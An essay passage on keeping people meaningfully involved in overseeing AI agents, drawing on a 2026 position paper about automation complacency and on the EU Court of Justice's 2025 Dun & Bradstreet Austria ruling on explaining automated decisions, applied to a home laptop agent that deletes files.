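Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue against reducing interaction too far. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they say that people who rarely need to step in lose track of what the system is doing, and eventually lose the skill to step in at all. They draw on decades of research into automation, including Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that better automation leaves its operators less prepared for when it fails. They want interfaces to add deliberate friction at important points, and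 employers to train supervisors, watch for fatigue and rotate people's duties.

This position paper draws much of its evidence from other kinds of automation. Its proposals for employers also don't fit a household, where the laptop's owner has nobody to take over the next shift. However, it identifies a difficulty with selective prompts. If the owner sees only one prompt a month, it will probably stand out, but the owner may have forgotten what the agent was doing and which folder holds the only copies. The prompt would have to supply context that a more involved user would already know.

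### Neither a formula nor every step

In February 2025, the European Union's highest court considered how much a company must explain to someone with no technical knowledge. The case, C-203/22, began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that CK's credit standing was too poor.

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, entitled CK to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and said that certain social and demographic data had counted equally. An Austrian court ruled that this was not enough, and the dispute then concerned what information would be sufficient. An expert appointed by a court in Vienna recommended giving CK the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each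 factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK, whose data was used in an automated decision, had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to that data. It added that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The court reasoned that the explanation should help people use their legal right to challenge certain automated decisions, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons.

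The laptop's log is like the description of every step, and the model's parameters are like the formula. Both may be complete and accurate and still leave the owner unable to object.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes a more useful explanation, saying it could be appropriate to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. CK might learn that the same assessment with a different address would have led to a contract. Such statements are short and need no technical knowledge. On the laptop, a counterfactual self-explanation could do the same job if someone had tested it.

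The ruling probably doesn't cover the laptop, where the owner approves the deletion of their own videos. It concerns decisions about a person that software makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects. The Court's reasoning still gives designers a useful test, which is whether the reader could use the explanation to object.

A short explanation can also be wrong, and CK had reason to suspect that this one was. Dun & Bradstreet's information indicated very good credit standing, but the actual assessment treated CK as unable to pay €10 a month. The expert in Vienna wanted CK to receive a list of scores from the surrounding year, calculated by the same rule, so that CK could check the company's account, which is harder to do with a brief summary.

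The Court addressed part of this problem by allowing different readers to see different amounts of information. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The customer can receive a short explanation while someone with more expertise examines the material behind it. An agent could likewise keep its full log for a technician, although on a home computer nobody would usually check the log until the owner noticed a problem.
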